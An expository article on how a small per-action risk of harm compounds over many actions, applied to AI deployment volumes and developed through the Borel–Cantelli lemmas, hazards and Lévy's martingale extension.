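# How a small fixed risk per action becomes near-certain harm over many actions

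## The arithmetic of a small risk taken many times

An action that carries a negligible risk of harm each time can become almost certain to cause harm at least once if it is repeated often enough. This matters for any system that repeats an action on a large scale, such as an airline, a chemical plant or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that answers requests from millions of people.

Suppose an AI system carries out actions one after another, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some serious harm, such as wiping a hospital's patient records. Write p for that chance, so p = 10^−6. It is easiest to work out first how likely the system is to cause no harm at all. A single action passes without harm with probability 1 − p, or 0.999999. If the actions have no bearing on one another, two in a row pass without harm with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with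 probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harm in n actions is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 10^−6 the formula gives these values.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 693,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000,000 | 95.0% |
| 4,600,000 | 99.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, a million actions will cause at least one harm a little less than two times in three. Harm is not certain because some runs of a million actions contain two or three harms and others contain none.

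When p is small, the chance of at least one harm is very close to the simpler expression 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. This works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). For a million actions at one in a million, the exact and approximate results agree to six decimal places. The approximation always underestimates the risk, and it gets worse as p grows. For ten actions at one in ten, it gives 63.2%, while the true risk is 65.1%. The chance of at least one harm never exceeds np, and it almost equals np while np is far below 1, which is why the first rows of the table rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in actions.

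The approximation depends only on the product np, so the chance of harm reaches 50% after about 0.69/p actions, 95% after about 3/p and 99% after about 4.6/p. (To get the 95% figure, set e^(−np) equal to 0.05, which makes np the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0.) The average wait for the first harm is 1/p actions, but a few very long runs pull that average up, and about 63% of runs meet the harm by then. As long as p is constant and known, a clean record doesn't change the expected wait. If p is one in a million, a system that has completed a million actions without harm still has a 63.2% chance of harm over the next million.

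### The assumptions and their names

The calculation depends on two assumptions. *Independence* means that knowing the outcomes of some actions doesn't change the probability of harm from the others. *Stationarity* means that the risk stays the same from one action to the next. Two quantities that are equal under these assumptions can differ when the assumptions fail, so it helps to treat them separately.

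The *per-action probability*, p_n, is the chance that action number n causes the harm, without taking earlier actions into account. The *hazard*, h_n, is the chance that action number n causes the harm given that no earlier action did. The two are equal when actions are independent, but otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a hidden defect that makes every action harmful. The per-action probability is then one in a million for every action, but the hazard drops to zero after one harmless action, because that action shows the defect is absent. A defect like this, common to many copies or actions of a system, is a *shared flaw*. Shared flaws make failures happen together, which is one reason to doubt that the failures of AI systems are independent.

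The *survival probability*, S_n, is the chance that none of the first n actions has caused the harm; in the worked case it is (1 − p)^n. The *cumulative hazard* is the sum of the hazards of all actions so far. With independence and stationarity that sum is np, so by the approximation above, the survival probability is about e raised to minus the cumulative hazard. This form also holds for actions of unequal risk if each hazard is small.

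The risk a chatbot poses usually varies from one query (a single request to the language model behind it) to the next, because most people ask harmless questions and a few ask dangerous ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour, such as usable instructions for making chlorine gas. They can estimate it by putting the same query to the model many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. The risk across n queries is then 1 minus the product of the (1 − p_i) terms, where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. If every p_i is the same, this is the formula already derived.

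The average risk per query can give the right total risk without showing which queries the risk comes from. Suppose that, out of a million queries, 999,000 carry no risk and the other 1,000 each carry a risk of one in a thousand. The chance of at least one harm is 63.2%, the same as if every query carried a risk of one in a million. Jones and colleagues note that much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

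### What counts as one action

A statement such as "the risk is one in a million" is meaningless without a unit of exposure. For AI, the unit could be, for example, a query, a task, an agent run (one assignment that an AI system works through by itself, often in hundreds of steps), a model release or a calendar year. The same system can look safe when its risk is measured in one unit and far too risky when it is measured in another.

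The numbers in this example are made up but unremarkable. An AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm per step, and a typical run takes 500 steps. The chance of harm per run is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^500, which is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A company that starts 10,000 such runs a year takes five million steps, so np is 5 and the chance of at least one harm within the year is 99.3%. One in a million per step, one in 2,000 per run and 99.3% per year are all correct, so a sales brochure and a safety report could give different figures for the same agent without either stating anything false.

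If the company will accept a 1% chance of harm per year, the agent's risk per step can be at most about 2 in a billion, which is about 500 times lower than it is now.

Both calculations assume that steps within a run fail independently. But steps in one run share the same instructions and misunderstandings, so failures may cluster, leaving fewer runs with any failure. Without independence, a risk of one in a million per step implies only that the risk per run is between one in a million and one in 2,000. That range is wide, so a direct count of harmful runs, if available, is better than an estimate built up from single steps.

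### How many actions AI systems take

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Public counts of actions are scarcer and older than counts of users. In August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, OpenAI said they sent more than 3 billion messages a day, according to reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek news item citing CNBC. If the number of messages per user has held steady since then, which it may well not have, the total is now around 5 billion a day.

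At the older figure of 3 billion messages a day, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 3,000 times a day, or once every 29 seconds. The 3 million actions that the table lists for a 95% chance of at least one harm would take less than a minute and a half. The one-in-a-million risk is an illustration, not an estimate for ChatGPT. Pre-release tests are much smaller. Jones and colleagues put the usual size of an evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of finding such a harm even once.

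Message counts are also becoming a less complete measure of activity. Mediasat reports that OpenAI now sells always-on personal agents, called dots, that act without a prompt from the user. A dot can browse websites on its own remote computer, sign in to accounts with the user's permission and prepare purchases for the user to confirm. A single request, or none, may set off a long series of actions, and a count of typed messages leaves out nearly all of them.

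Other companies publish volume in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports about 22 billion tokens a minute for the interfaces developers use to access its models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* gives 32 billion for the next quarter. Volume therefore doubled in about half a year, and if the risk per token stays the same, np per minute doubles too.

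To convert 32 billion tokens a minute into a number of actions, we need to know how many tokens a typical action uses. If it is a request of 1,000 tokens, the total is 32 million requests a minute. If it is an agent run of 100,000 tokens, the total is 320,000 runs a minute. A one-in-a-million risk per action would mean 32 harms a minute in the first case and about one every three minutes in the second.

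### Harm that ends the run and harm that recurs

So far the question has been whether the harm happens at least once, but that isn't the right question for every harm. A *terminal harm* ends the run or cannot be repaired, so only its first occurrence matters. Destroying the only copy of an archive is terminal for the archive, whereas a company that sends a customer the wrong invoice can correct it, and can make the same mistake again.

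For repairable harm, what matters is how often it happens. The expected number of harms is np, which can grow without limit. When np is 1, the chance of no harm is 36.8%, of exactly one harm also 36.8%, of two 18.4%, and of three or more 8.0%. An operator can budget for these harms by multiplying np by the cost of one repair and comparing the result with what the actions earn. Each harm also provides information about its cause, which may help the operator lower p before the next one.

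A terminal harm offers no such chance, because no actions follow it. It also ends the benefits. If each action is worth b and the run continues until the first harm, the run earns about b/p on average. For actions worth one cent each and a risk of one in a million per action, that is $10,000. This figure leaves out the cost of the harm itself, which may be far larger.

Whether a harm is terminal depends on whose run we are considering. A fatal car crash is terminal for the people it kills, but for a country's road traffic it is a recurring harm that the authorities count, study and try to make less frequent. Similarly, an AI agent that ruins a small firm ends that firm's run, while the developer continues almost unaffected.

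### Certain in an endless run, likely in a planned one

As the number of actions n grows, (1 − p)^n eventually falls below any positive number, however small p is, provided p stays fixed above zero. The probability that an endless run avoids the harm is therefore zero, and the harm occurs *almost surely*, the mathematical term for "with probability 1". The word "almost" is there because an endless run without harm remains conceivable, just as a fair coin could conceivably land heads for ever. If the harm is repairable, the same reasoning applies again after each occurrence, so the harm happens *infinitely often*.

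The Borel–Cantelli lemma and its converse generalize this result to risks that change over time. Their conclusions depend on whether the risks are *summable*, meaning that they add up to a finite total. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on is summable because it adds up to 1, but a constant risk of one in a million is not, because its sum grows without limit.

However, the certainty of harm in an endless run doesn't help anyone judge a particular plan or choose between systems, because it holds for any fixed risk above zero. A system that handles 3 billion messages a day handles about 1.1 trillion a year. If the risk is one in a million per message, the average wait for harm is 29 seconds. If the risk is 10^−15, harm is just as certain in an endless run, but the average wait is about 900 years. At this lower risk, np for one year is 0.0011, so the chance of harm is about 0.11% within the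 year and 8.4% over 80 years.

For a run of planned length, the chance of harm can be estimated from np, the number of actions times the risk per action. If np is far below 1, the chance of harm is about np itself. If np is near 1, harm is more likely than not, and by the time np reaches 3 the operator should expect it. Operators can also use np to set a target. To keep the chance of harm below 1% over a year of 1.1 trillion messages, the risk per message has to be under about one in 109 trillion.

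An operator may accept a 1% risk for one year and, when the year has gone well, accept it again. If the yearly risk does not change, the chance of harm is 9.6% over ten years and 63.4% over a hundred. Each yearly decision may look reasonable by itself, but the n in the formula should be the total number of actions the system will take before somebody switches it off for good, and usually nobody knows that number at the first approval.

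## The Borel–Cantelli lemma and its converse

In practice the risk per action rarely stays the same. Developers fix faults, which lowers it, and users find new tasks for a system, which may raise it. The Borel–Cantelli lemma applies when the per-action probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3 and so on have a finite sum. Its converse applies when the sum is infinite and the actions meet a further condition, usually independence.

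Both results concern harm that happens infinitely often, meaning that however many actions have been taken, at least one more harm will follow. Otherwise, the run has a last harm or no harm at all. Both proofs therefore pick an action number N, work out the chance of at least one harm after action N, and let N grow.

### Risks with a finite sum

The first lemma is this: if the p_n are summable, then almost surely only finitely many of the harms occur.

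The proof uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Adding the chances of two events double-counts the outcomes in which both happen, so the sum may be too large but is never too small. The rule also holds for an infinite list of events.

1. Pick an action number N. By the union bound, the chance of at least one harm after action N is at most p_(N+1) + p_(N+2) + …, the *tail sum*.
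2. Because the whole sum is finite, its first N terms come as close to the total as we like when N is large. The tail sum is what remains, so it shrinks to zero as N grows.
3. If harm happens infinitely often, there is a harm after action N for every N. The chance of harm infinitely often is therefore no larger than any of the tail sums, and since these shrink to zero, it must be zero.

None of these steps depends on how the harms are related, so the lemma holds whether they are independent or all come from the same faulty component.

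The first step is useful by itself for a run of realistic length. Suppose a company releases a new version of an AI agent every month. The first version has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, and each later version has half the chance of the one before. These chances add up to 2%. The tail sum after the tenth version is 1% divided by 512, so the chance of any serious incident from the eleventh version onwards is at most about one in 51,000. This bound holds even if the versions share most of their code and tend to fail together. But it depends on the company halving the risk every month for ever, which no test of the current version can establish.

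*On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (Arthan and Oliva, 2020) points out that the tail-sum bound is the best possible without further assumptions about the events. The bound is exact if at most one of the harms can happen, because then no outcome is counted twice.

The tail sum is also the expected number of harms after action N, whether or not the actions are independent. This gives a second proof of the lemma. If there were a positive probability of infinitely many harms, the expected number of harms would be infinite, but it equals the sum of the p_n, which is finite.

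### Finitely many harms may still be many

The first lemma guarantees that the harms eventually stop, but many can occur before then. Suppose each of the first thousand actions has a 10% chance of causing harm and all later actions are safe. The probabilities sum to 100, which is finite, so the lemma applies, but that sum is also the expected number of harms. If the actions are independent, the chance of avoiding harm entirely is about 2 in 10^46. An operator who can repair each harm may find this acceptable, but if a single harm would be terminal, satisfying the lemma's condition does not make the operator safe.

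The lemma also doesn't give an action number by which the harms will have stopped. An operator who has seen no harm for a year can't tell whether the last one has already happened. The tail sum bounds the chance of another harm, but calculating it requires knowing the future p_n.

To conclude that harm will probably never happen, the operator needs the sum of the p_n to be well below 1. By the union bound over all actions, the chance of no harm at all is at least 1 minus this sum, which is at least 98% in the example of the monthly versions. Once the sum reaches 1, harm may be certain. Suppose a saboteur hides a fault that will go off exactly once. The saboteur tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses determines the action at which the fault goes off. This is action 1 with probability 1/2, action 2 with probability 1/4, action 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. These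 probabilities add up to 1 and none is above 1/2, but the harm is certain to happen.

If the actions are independent, however, and every p_n is below 1, a finite sum of the p_n leaves some chance of no harm at all. For some N, the probabilities after action N sum to less than 1/2, so the chance of no harm after action N is more than 1/2. The chance of no harm in the first N actions is a product of N positive numbers, so it is also positive. By independence, the chance of no harm at all is the product of these two chances, which is positive. For independent actions with the saboteur's probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chance of no harm is about 28.9%.

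When the sum of the risks is finite, the chance of avoiding harm altogether can be positive but still small. For independent actions, this chance is at most e raised to minus the sum, as the proof of the second lemma will show. A sum of 10, for example, leaves at most one chance in 22,000.

### Independent risks with an infinite sum

The second lemma is the converse. If the actions are independent and the sum of the p_n is infinite, then the harm almost surely happens infinitely often.

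Its proof needs one inequality, that 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for every x. The line 1 − x is tangent to the curve e^(−x) at x = 0, and the curve bends upwards, so it never drops below the line.

1. Pick an action number N and a later one, M. By independence, the chance of no harm from action N+1 to action M is the product (1 − p_(N+1)) × … × (1 − p_M).
2. Replace each factor 1 − p_n with e^(−p_n), which is at least as large. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the chance of no harm is at most e^(−(p_(N+1) + … + p_M)).
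3. The first N terms account for only a finite part of the infinite sum, so the sum from N+1 to M grows without limit as M grows. The bound falls to zero, and the chance of no harm ever again after action N is therefore zero.
4. Harm fails to happen infinitely often only if, for some N, no harm follows action N. For each N that has probability zero. By the union bound, the chance that it happens for any N at all is at most a sum of zeros, which is zero.

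Only the first step uses independence.

The earlier result for a fixed risk above zero follows because the sum of such risks is infinite. The sum is also infinite if the risk varies but never falls below some fixed level above zero, and it can be infinite even if the risk approaches zero.

Arthan and Oliva prove a version of the second step for finite runs. If the probabilities of harm from a run of independent actions add up to at least s, the chance of at least one harm is at least 1 − e^(−s). The percentages given earlier for a small constant risk, such as 63.2% for a sum of 1, are therefore minimums for independent risks of any size in any order.

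Arthan and Oliva consider throws of a fair k-sided die to check whether a better minimum is possible. The chance that a given face comes up at least once in k throws is 66.5% for a six-sided die and 63.4% for a 100-sided one. As the number of sides grows, the chance approaches 63.2%, so no higher minimum would hold in every case.

### Certain harm with no date

We cannot tell from an infinite sum of probabilities when the harm will happen. In *Unit 9*, a 2026 Harvard course handout, Oliver Knill applies the second lemma to a monkey typing at random. He assumes that *Hamlet* has 180,000 characters and the keyboard has 26 keys, so each attempt at the play succeeds with probability 26^(−180,000), or about one in 10^254,695. Because the attempts are independent and the probability never changes, the monkey types *Hamlet* infinitely often if it has endless time. Knill notes that monkeys live less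 than 5,000 weeks, which is far too short to expect even one success.

When the risk falls from one action to the next, even the average wait may be infinite. Take independent actions, numbered from 2, where action n has probability 1/n of causing harm. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite, because 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, the next four terms together exceed 1/2, so do the next eight, and so on. The second lemma therefore applies. The chance of no harm up to action M is

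1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (M − 1)/M = 1/M

since each numerator cancels the denominator before it. This goes to zero, so harm is certain in an endless run. But the average number of the action that first causes harm equals the sum of the survival probabilities, 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

The gaps between harms also grow. In this example, the chance of no harm between action N and action M is N/M. After a million actions, the operator would have to continue to action 100 million to have a 99% chance of seeing another harm. After 100 million actions, the operator would have to continue to action 10 billion for the same chance. Harm recurs forever if the system never stops, but a system that will retire at action 2 million has a 50% chance of avoiding any harm in its second million.

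The definition of p_n matters for terminal harm. If the harm ends the run, action 500 can cause it only if the first 499 actions did not. If p_n is the chance that the run actually ends at action n, these chances add up to the chance that the run ever ends, which is at most 1. The sum is finite however dangerous the system is, so the first lemma shows only that a run doesn't end infinitely many times, which is obvious. To apply the second lemma, we have to define p_n as the chance that action n would cause the harm if the system got that far, and assume that these hypothetical outcomes are independent. Using the hazard, which takes account of the record so far, avoids these hypotheticals.

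### Why the converse needs an assumption

Without independence, harm can be unlikely even when the sum of the p_n is infinite. The hidden defect described earlier is present or absent before the run starts, and makes either every action harmful or none. If the chance of the defect is p, each p_n equals p and their sum is infinite, but the chance of any harm stays at p however long the run continues. With p at one in a million, the chance of harm over a million actions is one in a million, compared with 63.2% if the actions were independent.

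Knowing the p_n is not enough to detect a shared flaw of this kind. A tester could estimate p_500 by starting many fresh systems and recording only what each does at action 500, but would find the same p_500 whether one toss decided each run or every action had its own toss. To tell the two cases apart, the tester would have to compare different actions within the same run.

The risk per action can also fall so that the sum stays infinite but the harms always stop. Let U be a random number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 before the run starts. Number the actions from 2, and let action n cause harm when U is below 1/n. Each action then has probability 1/n of causing harm, as in the independent example. If U is 1/2 or more, no action causes harm. If U is 0.13, actions 2 to 7 cause harm, but action 8 does not, because 1/8 is 0.125, and neither do any later actions. Unless U is exactly zero,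 which has probability zero, 1/n eventually falls below U and the harms stop. Harm therefore occurs at some point with probability 1/2 and infinitely often with probability zero. Knill's handout uses nearly the same example but starts at n = 1, which makes the first harm certain.

A bridge of fixed but unknown strength that carries a lighter lorry each day would behave similarly. If it holds on the first day, it will hold on every later day. The daily probabilities of failure, as judged before the first crossing, can add up to infinity even though that crossing determines whether the bridge will ever fail.

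In the example with U, the expected number of harms is the sum of the p_n, which is infinite, yet half of all runs have no harm and the rest have only finitely many. The second proof of the first lemma does not work in reverse because an infinite average can come from rare runs with enormous numbers of harms.

The chance of harm infinitely often can also lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Arthan and Oliva construct such cases by letting event n happen when U is at most q_n, where the numbers q_n never decrease and approach a limit q. The events then happen infinitely often with probability q. When all the q_n are equal, this is the single coin toss again. If the events are independent, the probability can only be 0, when the sum of their probabilities is finite, or 1, when the sum is infinite. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel-Cantelli lemma* calls this rule the "Borel criterion".

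### Independence between pairs is enough

The converse still holds if the events are only *pairwise independent*, meaning that knowing whether one event occurred doesn't change the probability of any other single event. Groups of three or more may still be dependent. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. Action 1 causes harm if the first coin lands heads, action 2 if the second does, and action 3 if the two coins land differently. Any two of these harms are independent, but the first two outcomes together determine the third.

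Erdős and Rényi proved in 1959 that the second lemma holds for pairwise independent events. Biró and Curbelo (2020) collect this and several weaker conditions in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, with proofs meant for mathematicians outside probability theory. One condition is that no two events are positively correlated, which means one harm never makes another particular harm more likely.

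Suppose the harms are pairwise independent, and let m be the expected number of harms in a stretch of actions. The variance of the number of harms (its average squared distance from m) is then at most m. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a result far from the average, so the chance of no harm in the stretch is at most m/m^2, or 1/m. When the sum of the probabilities is infinite, m grows without limit as the stretch gets longer, wherever it starts. The chance of no further harm is therefore zero, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

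For finite runs, pairwise independence gives a weaker bound than full independence. If the expected number of harms is 20, the chance of no harm is at most about 2 in a billion under full independence, but pairwise independence guarantees only that it is at most 5%. The two-coin example shows that the stronger bound can fail under pairwise independence. The expected number of harms there is 1.5, so the stronger bound would be e^(−1.5), or 22.3%, but all three actions are harmless whenever both coins land tails, which has a 25% chance.

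Biró and Curbelo also prove that, under the same conditions and with an infinite sum, the number of harms divided by the expected number approaches 1 almost surely. With independent risks of 1/n, the expected number is about 13 in the first million actions and about 14 more by action one trillion. Over a long enough run, the actual count will stay within a small percentage of the expected count.

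This weaker condition doesn't cover the coin toss that decides every action, or the example with U. In both, one harm makes others more likely, as would happen if an AI system's failures came from a shared flaw. When failures are correlated in this way, an infinite sum of probabilities isn't enough, and we also need to know how strongly the failures are correlated.

### Borel, Cantelli and an early mistake about independence

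The French mathematician Émile Borel published the result in 1909. Barone and Novikoff (1978), in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*, describe how he calculated, for an infinite sequence of independent trials, the probability of no successes, of exactly k successes and of infinitely many. He found that the probability of infinitely many successes was 0 if the sum of the trials' success probabilities was finite and 1 if it was infinite.

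Borel assumed independence in both cases, although the case of a finite sum doesn't need it. Barone and Novikoff find this surprising, because in 1903 he had already stated a geometric version of the first lemma without assuming independence. He showed that if the volumes of regions of space have a finite sum, the points that lie in infinitely many of those regions can be covered by regions of arbitrarily small total volume. Barone and Novikoff suggest that he regarded independence as the essential principle of his new theory and did not see how far probability behaves like volume.

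The Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli dropped the unnecessary assumption in 1917. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), in the same period he also rediscovered another of Borel's results, the strong law of large numbers, without citing him. For a fair coin, this law means that the share of heads in an endless run of tosses almost surely approaches one half.

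Borel himself applied the infinite-sum case to events that were not independent. He was studying continued fractions, which write a number between 0 and 1 as 1/(a_1 + 1/(a_2 + 1/(a_3 + …))), where the terms a_1, a_2, a_3, … are whole numbers. He wanted to know whether, for a number picked at random, a_n would exceed a rising threshold infinitely often, and he treated the terms as independent trials. F. Bernstein pointed out the error in 1911. Henri Lebesgue had already made the same objection in a private letter, which Borel later admitted he had forgotten.

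Borel's conclusion about continued fractions was correct, and Bernstein gave a valid proof by bounding the chance of a large a_n for any values of the earlier terms, without assuming independence. Borel extended this method to general sequences of trials in 1912. Suppose each trial has a minimum chance of success that holds whatever happened in the earlier trials. If these minimums have an infinite sum, then successes almost surely happen infinitely often.

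## Risk given the record so far: the conditional forms

Borel's condition of 1912 requires a minimum risk after every possible sequence of earlier outcomes. This is more than we need for the first harm, because the risk of an action after an earlier harm does not affect when the first one comes. The timing of the first harm depends on the hazard h_n, the probability that action n causes harm given that no earlier action has. The per-action probability p_n averages over all runs, including those in which harm has already happened.

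### Survival as a product

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. To get through n actions without harm, a system must get through n − 1 of them and then through action n. The chance of the first part is S_(n−1), and the chance of the second part given the first is 1 − h_n, so S_n = S_(n−1) × (1 − h_n). Repeating this step for S_(n−1), S_(n−2) and so on back to the start gives

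S_n = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

The identity is exact and doesn't require independence, because each hazard already takes account of what a clean record implies about the next action.

Suppose someone deals a shuffled pack of 52 cards one at a time, and the ace of spades is the harm. The ace is equally likely to be anywhere in the pack, so p_n is 1/52 for every card. The hazard rises, because each harmless card leaves fewer places where the ace can be. After n − 1 harmless cards, 53 − n cards remain, so h_n is 1/(53 − n), which is 1/27 at card 26 and 1 at card 52. The chance of getting through 26 cards is

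51/52 × 50/51 × … × 26/27 = 26/52

or one half, as it should be for half the pack. Using p_n in place of h_n would give (51/52)^26, or 60.4%.

With the hidden defect described earlier, the hazard falls to zero after the first action instead, and the product stays at 1 − p.

### When survival for ever is possible

S_n never rises as n grows, and its limit is the chance that an endless run contains no harm. This limit is above zero if and only if the hazards have a finite sum and each is below 1.

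One direction uses the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x) from the second lemma. Applying it to each factor gives S_n ≤ e^(−H_n), where H_n = h_1 + … + h_n is the cumulative hazard, so S_n tends to zero if the hazards have an infinite sum. If any hazard equals 1, its factor in the product is zero and the run cannot pass that action.

For the other direction, if a and b are between 0 and 1, then (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − a − b. Repeating this step shows that a product of any number of these factors is at least 1 minus the sum of the numbers. Suppose the hazards are summable and each is below 1. Then there is an N for which the hazards after action N sum to less than 1/2. A system that completes N actions without harm has at least a 1/2 chance of avoiding it forever. The chance of completing those N actions without harm is S_N, which is positive because it is a product of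 finitely many positive numbers. The chance of surviving forever is therefore at least S_N/2, which is also positive.

The same two inequalities give limits for a run of planned length:

1 − H_n ≤ S_n ≤ e^(−H_n)

If the cumulative hazard of a year's work is 0.01, the chance of a year without harm is between 99% and 99.005%, however the actions depend on one another. If it is 3, that chance is at most 5%.

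If the hazard never falls below some fixed c > 0, terminal harm occurs with probability 1. S_n is then at most (1 − c)^n, and the average wait for the harm is at most 1/c actions. If c is one in a million, the chance of harm within a million actions is at least 63.2%, which is the chance for independent actions that each carry a one-in-a-million risk. A fixed lower bound on p_n would not guarantee terminal harm, as the hidden defect shows.

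### A certain harm whose probabilities sum to 1

The saboteur's fault described earlier is certain to go off exactly once, although its per-action probabilities sum to only 1, because its hazard is 1/2 at every action. The probability that the fault has not gone off in the first n − 1 actions is 2^(−(n−1)), and the probability that it goes off at action n is 2^(−n). The hazard is the second probability divided by the first.

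The following table compares this fault with independent actions that have the same per-action probabilities. For the independent actions, the hazard equals p_n.

| Action n | p_n in both cases | Hazard with the saboteur | Survival with the saboteur | Survival with independent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 32.8% |
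| 4 | 6.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 50% | 0.098% | 28.9% |

The difference can mislead anyone who counts incidents across a fleet. Suppose 1,024 systems each contain such a fault and each stops when the fault goes off. On average, half of the systems still running fail at each action, so 512 fail at the first, 256 at the second, 128 at the third and one at the tenth. The counts fall only because fewer systems are left to fail, but the decline looks like an improvement in safety. To estimate the hazard, an analyst has to divide each count by the number of systems that reached that action. Dividing by the original 1,024 gives p_n, which falls for the same reason as the counts.

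### From one harm to endless harm

An infinite sum of hazards guarantees at least one harm, but not a second. In *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma* (1952), Chung and Erdős credit Borel with observing that the second lemma does not need independence if the probabilities of harm, given no harm before, have an infinite sum. The saboteur's fault meets that condition when the count starts at action 1, yet it causes harm only once. To conclude that harm recurs forever, we need the condition to hold from every starting action.

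Biró and Curbelo prove that this stronger requirement is both necessary and sufficient for harm to occur infinitely often almost surely. For any starting action m, each action from m onwards has some chance of causing harm given no harm since m, whatever happened before m. The requirement is that these chances sum to infinity for every m. For the saboteur's fault with m = 2, they are 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, roughly halving each time. Their sum is finite because the longer the record stays clean from action 2 onwards, the more likely it is that the fault went off at action 1.

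When the chance of harm depends only on whether the previous action caused harm, a single series determines whether harm keeps recurring. Stepanov (2013) proves this in *On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* for harms whose p_n tend to zero. The series is the sum, over all n, of the chance that action n + 1 causes harm given that action n did not. If the sum is infinite, harm almost surely recurs forever, and if it is finite, the harms almost surely stop.

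This helps when harms come in outbreaks. Number the actions from 2, and suppose that after a harmless action n the next action starts an outbreak with probability 1/n², while after a harmful action n the outbreak continues with probability 1 − 1/n. An outbreak that begins at action 100 has about a 50% chance of reaching action 200 and a 1% chance of reaching action 10,000. Every outbreak ends, but the average length is infinite. The harms eventually stop because the probabilities 1/n² have a finite sum, so only finitely many outbreaks begin. The p_n alone could not rule out endless harm, because their sum is infinite.

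### Lévy's extension

The hazard at action n is a single number, fixed before the run begins. Operators usually know more than whether harm has occurred. They may have logs of near misses, the software version and a list of the tasks done so far. The conditional risk r_n is the chance that action n causes harm given everything recorded before it. Two runs that have both avoided harm so far can have different values of r_n, and the hazard is the average of r_n over all runs with no harm before action n.

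The growing record of the run is its *history*. Mathematicians call it a filtration, which *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib* (Ying and Degenne, 2022) describes as the information available up to some time. The history must at least include which earlier actions caused harm.

The mathematician Paul Lévy published the general result in 1937. Harm occurs infinitely often in exactly those runs where r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + … is infinite, apart from a set of runs with total probability zero. The result holds however the actions depend on one another.

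Both Borel–Cantelli lemmas follow from this result, as Roch (2012) points out in the lecture notes *Martingales in L2 (continued)*. For the first, the average of r_1 + r_2 + … over all runs is p_1 + p_2 + …, so if the p_n have a finite sum, the r_n have a finite sum in almost every run. For the second, if the actions are independent and the history contains only their outcomes, r_n equals p_n, so the r_n have an infinite sum in every run whenever the p_n do.

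Lévy's result also covers cases in which harm occurs infinitely often in some runs but not in others. In the hidden-defect example, r_n is 1 from the second action onwards if the defect is present and 0 if it is absent. The sum of the r_n is infinite in the defective runs and finite in the others, so harm occurs infinitely often with probability p.

The proof uses a *martingale*, a model of a fair game. Ying and Degenne give the example of a player who gains 1 when a coin lands heads and loses 1 when it lands tails. Whatever the tosses so far, the player's expected money after any later toss equals the amount the player has now.

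*Doob decomposition and martingales with bounded increments* (Gravner, 2024) gives a short version of the proof, which can be described as a game. Before each action, a player buys a ticket that pays 1 if the action causes harm. The ticket for action n costs r_n, the probability of harm given the history, so its price equals its expected payout and the game is fair. After n actions, the player's balance is the number of harms so far minus r_1 + … + r_n. No single action changes the balance by more than 1.

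1. Stop the game when the balance first reaches some level K. The stopped balance can't exceed K + 1. By a theorem of the American mathematician Joseph Doob, a martingale with such a ceiling almost surely settles towards a finite value.
2. The balance therefore settles in almost every run where it stays below some ceiling. By the same argument turned upside down, it settles in almost every run where it stays above some floor. In the remaining runs, it rises above every level and falls below every level.
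3. If the balance settles, the number of harms and the sum of the r_n stay within a finite distance of each other. Either both are finite or both are infinite.
4. If the balance swings without limit, both are infinite. The balance can never be higher than the number of harms, so there is no limit to the harms. It can never be lower than minus the sum of the r_n, so that sum has no limit either.

Ying and Degenne used Lean, a computer language in which a program checks every step of a proof, to write out proofs of Lévy's result and the convergence theorem it depends on. The whole project took about 9,200 lines of code.

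Roch also proves that in runs where the sum of the r_n is infinite, the number of harms divided by that sum approaches 1. An operator with correct values of r_n could therefore use their running total to forecast the number of repairable harms in a long run, even if the actions are strongly dependent.

### Reading Lévy's result when harm ends the run

A terminal harm can occur at most once in a run, because the system stops acting afterwards. To apply Lévy's result, we set r_n to zero for every action after the harm. The result then implies that the sum of the r_n is finite in almost every run, whether or not the harm occurs. The probability that a run never meets the harm while its r_n sum to infinity is therefore zero. So if the r_n would sum to infinity whenever a run continued forever without the harm, the terminal harm is almost sure to occur.

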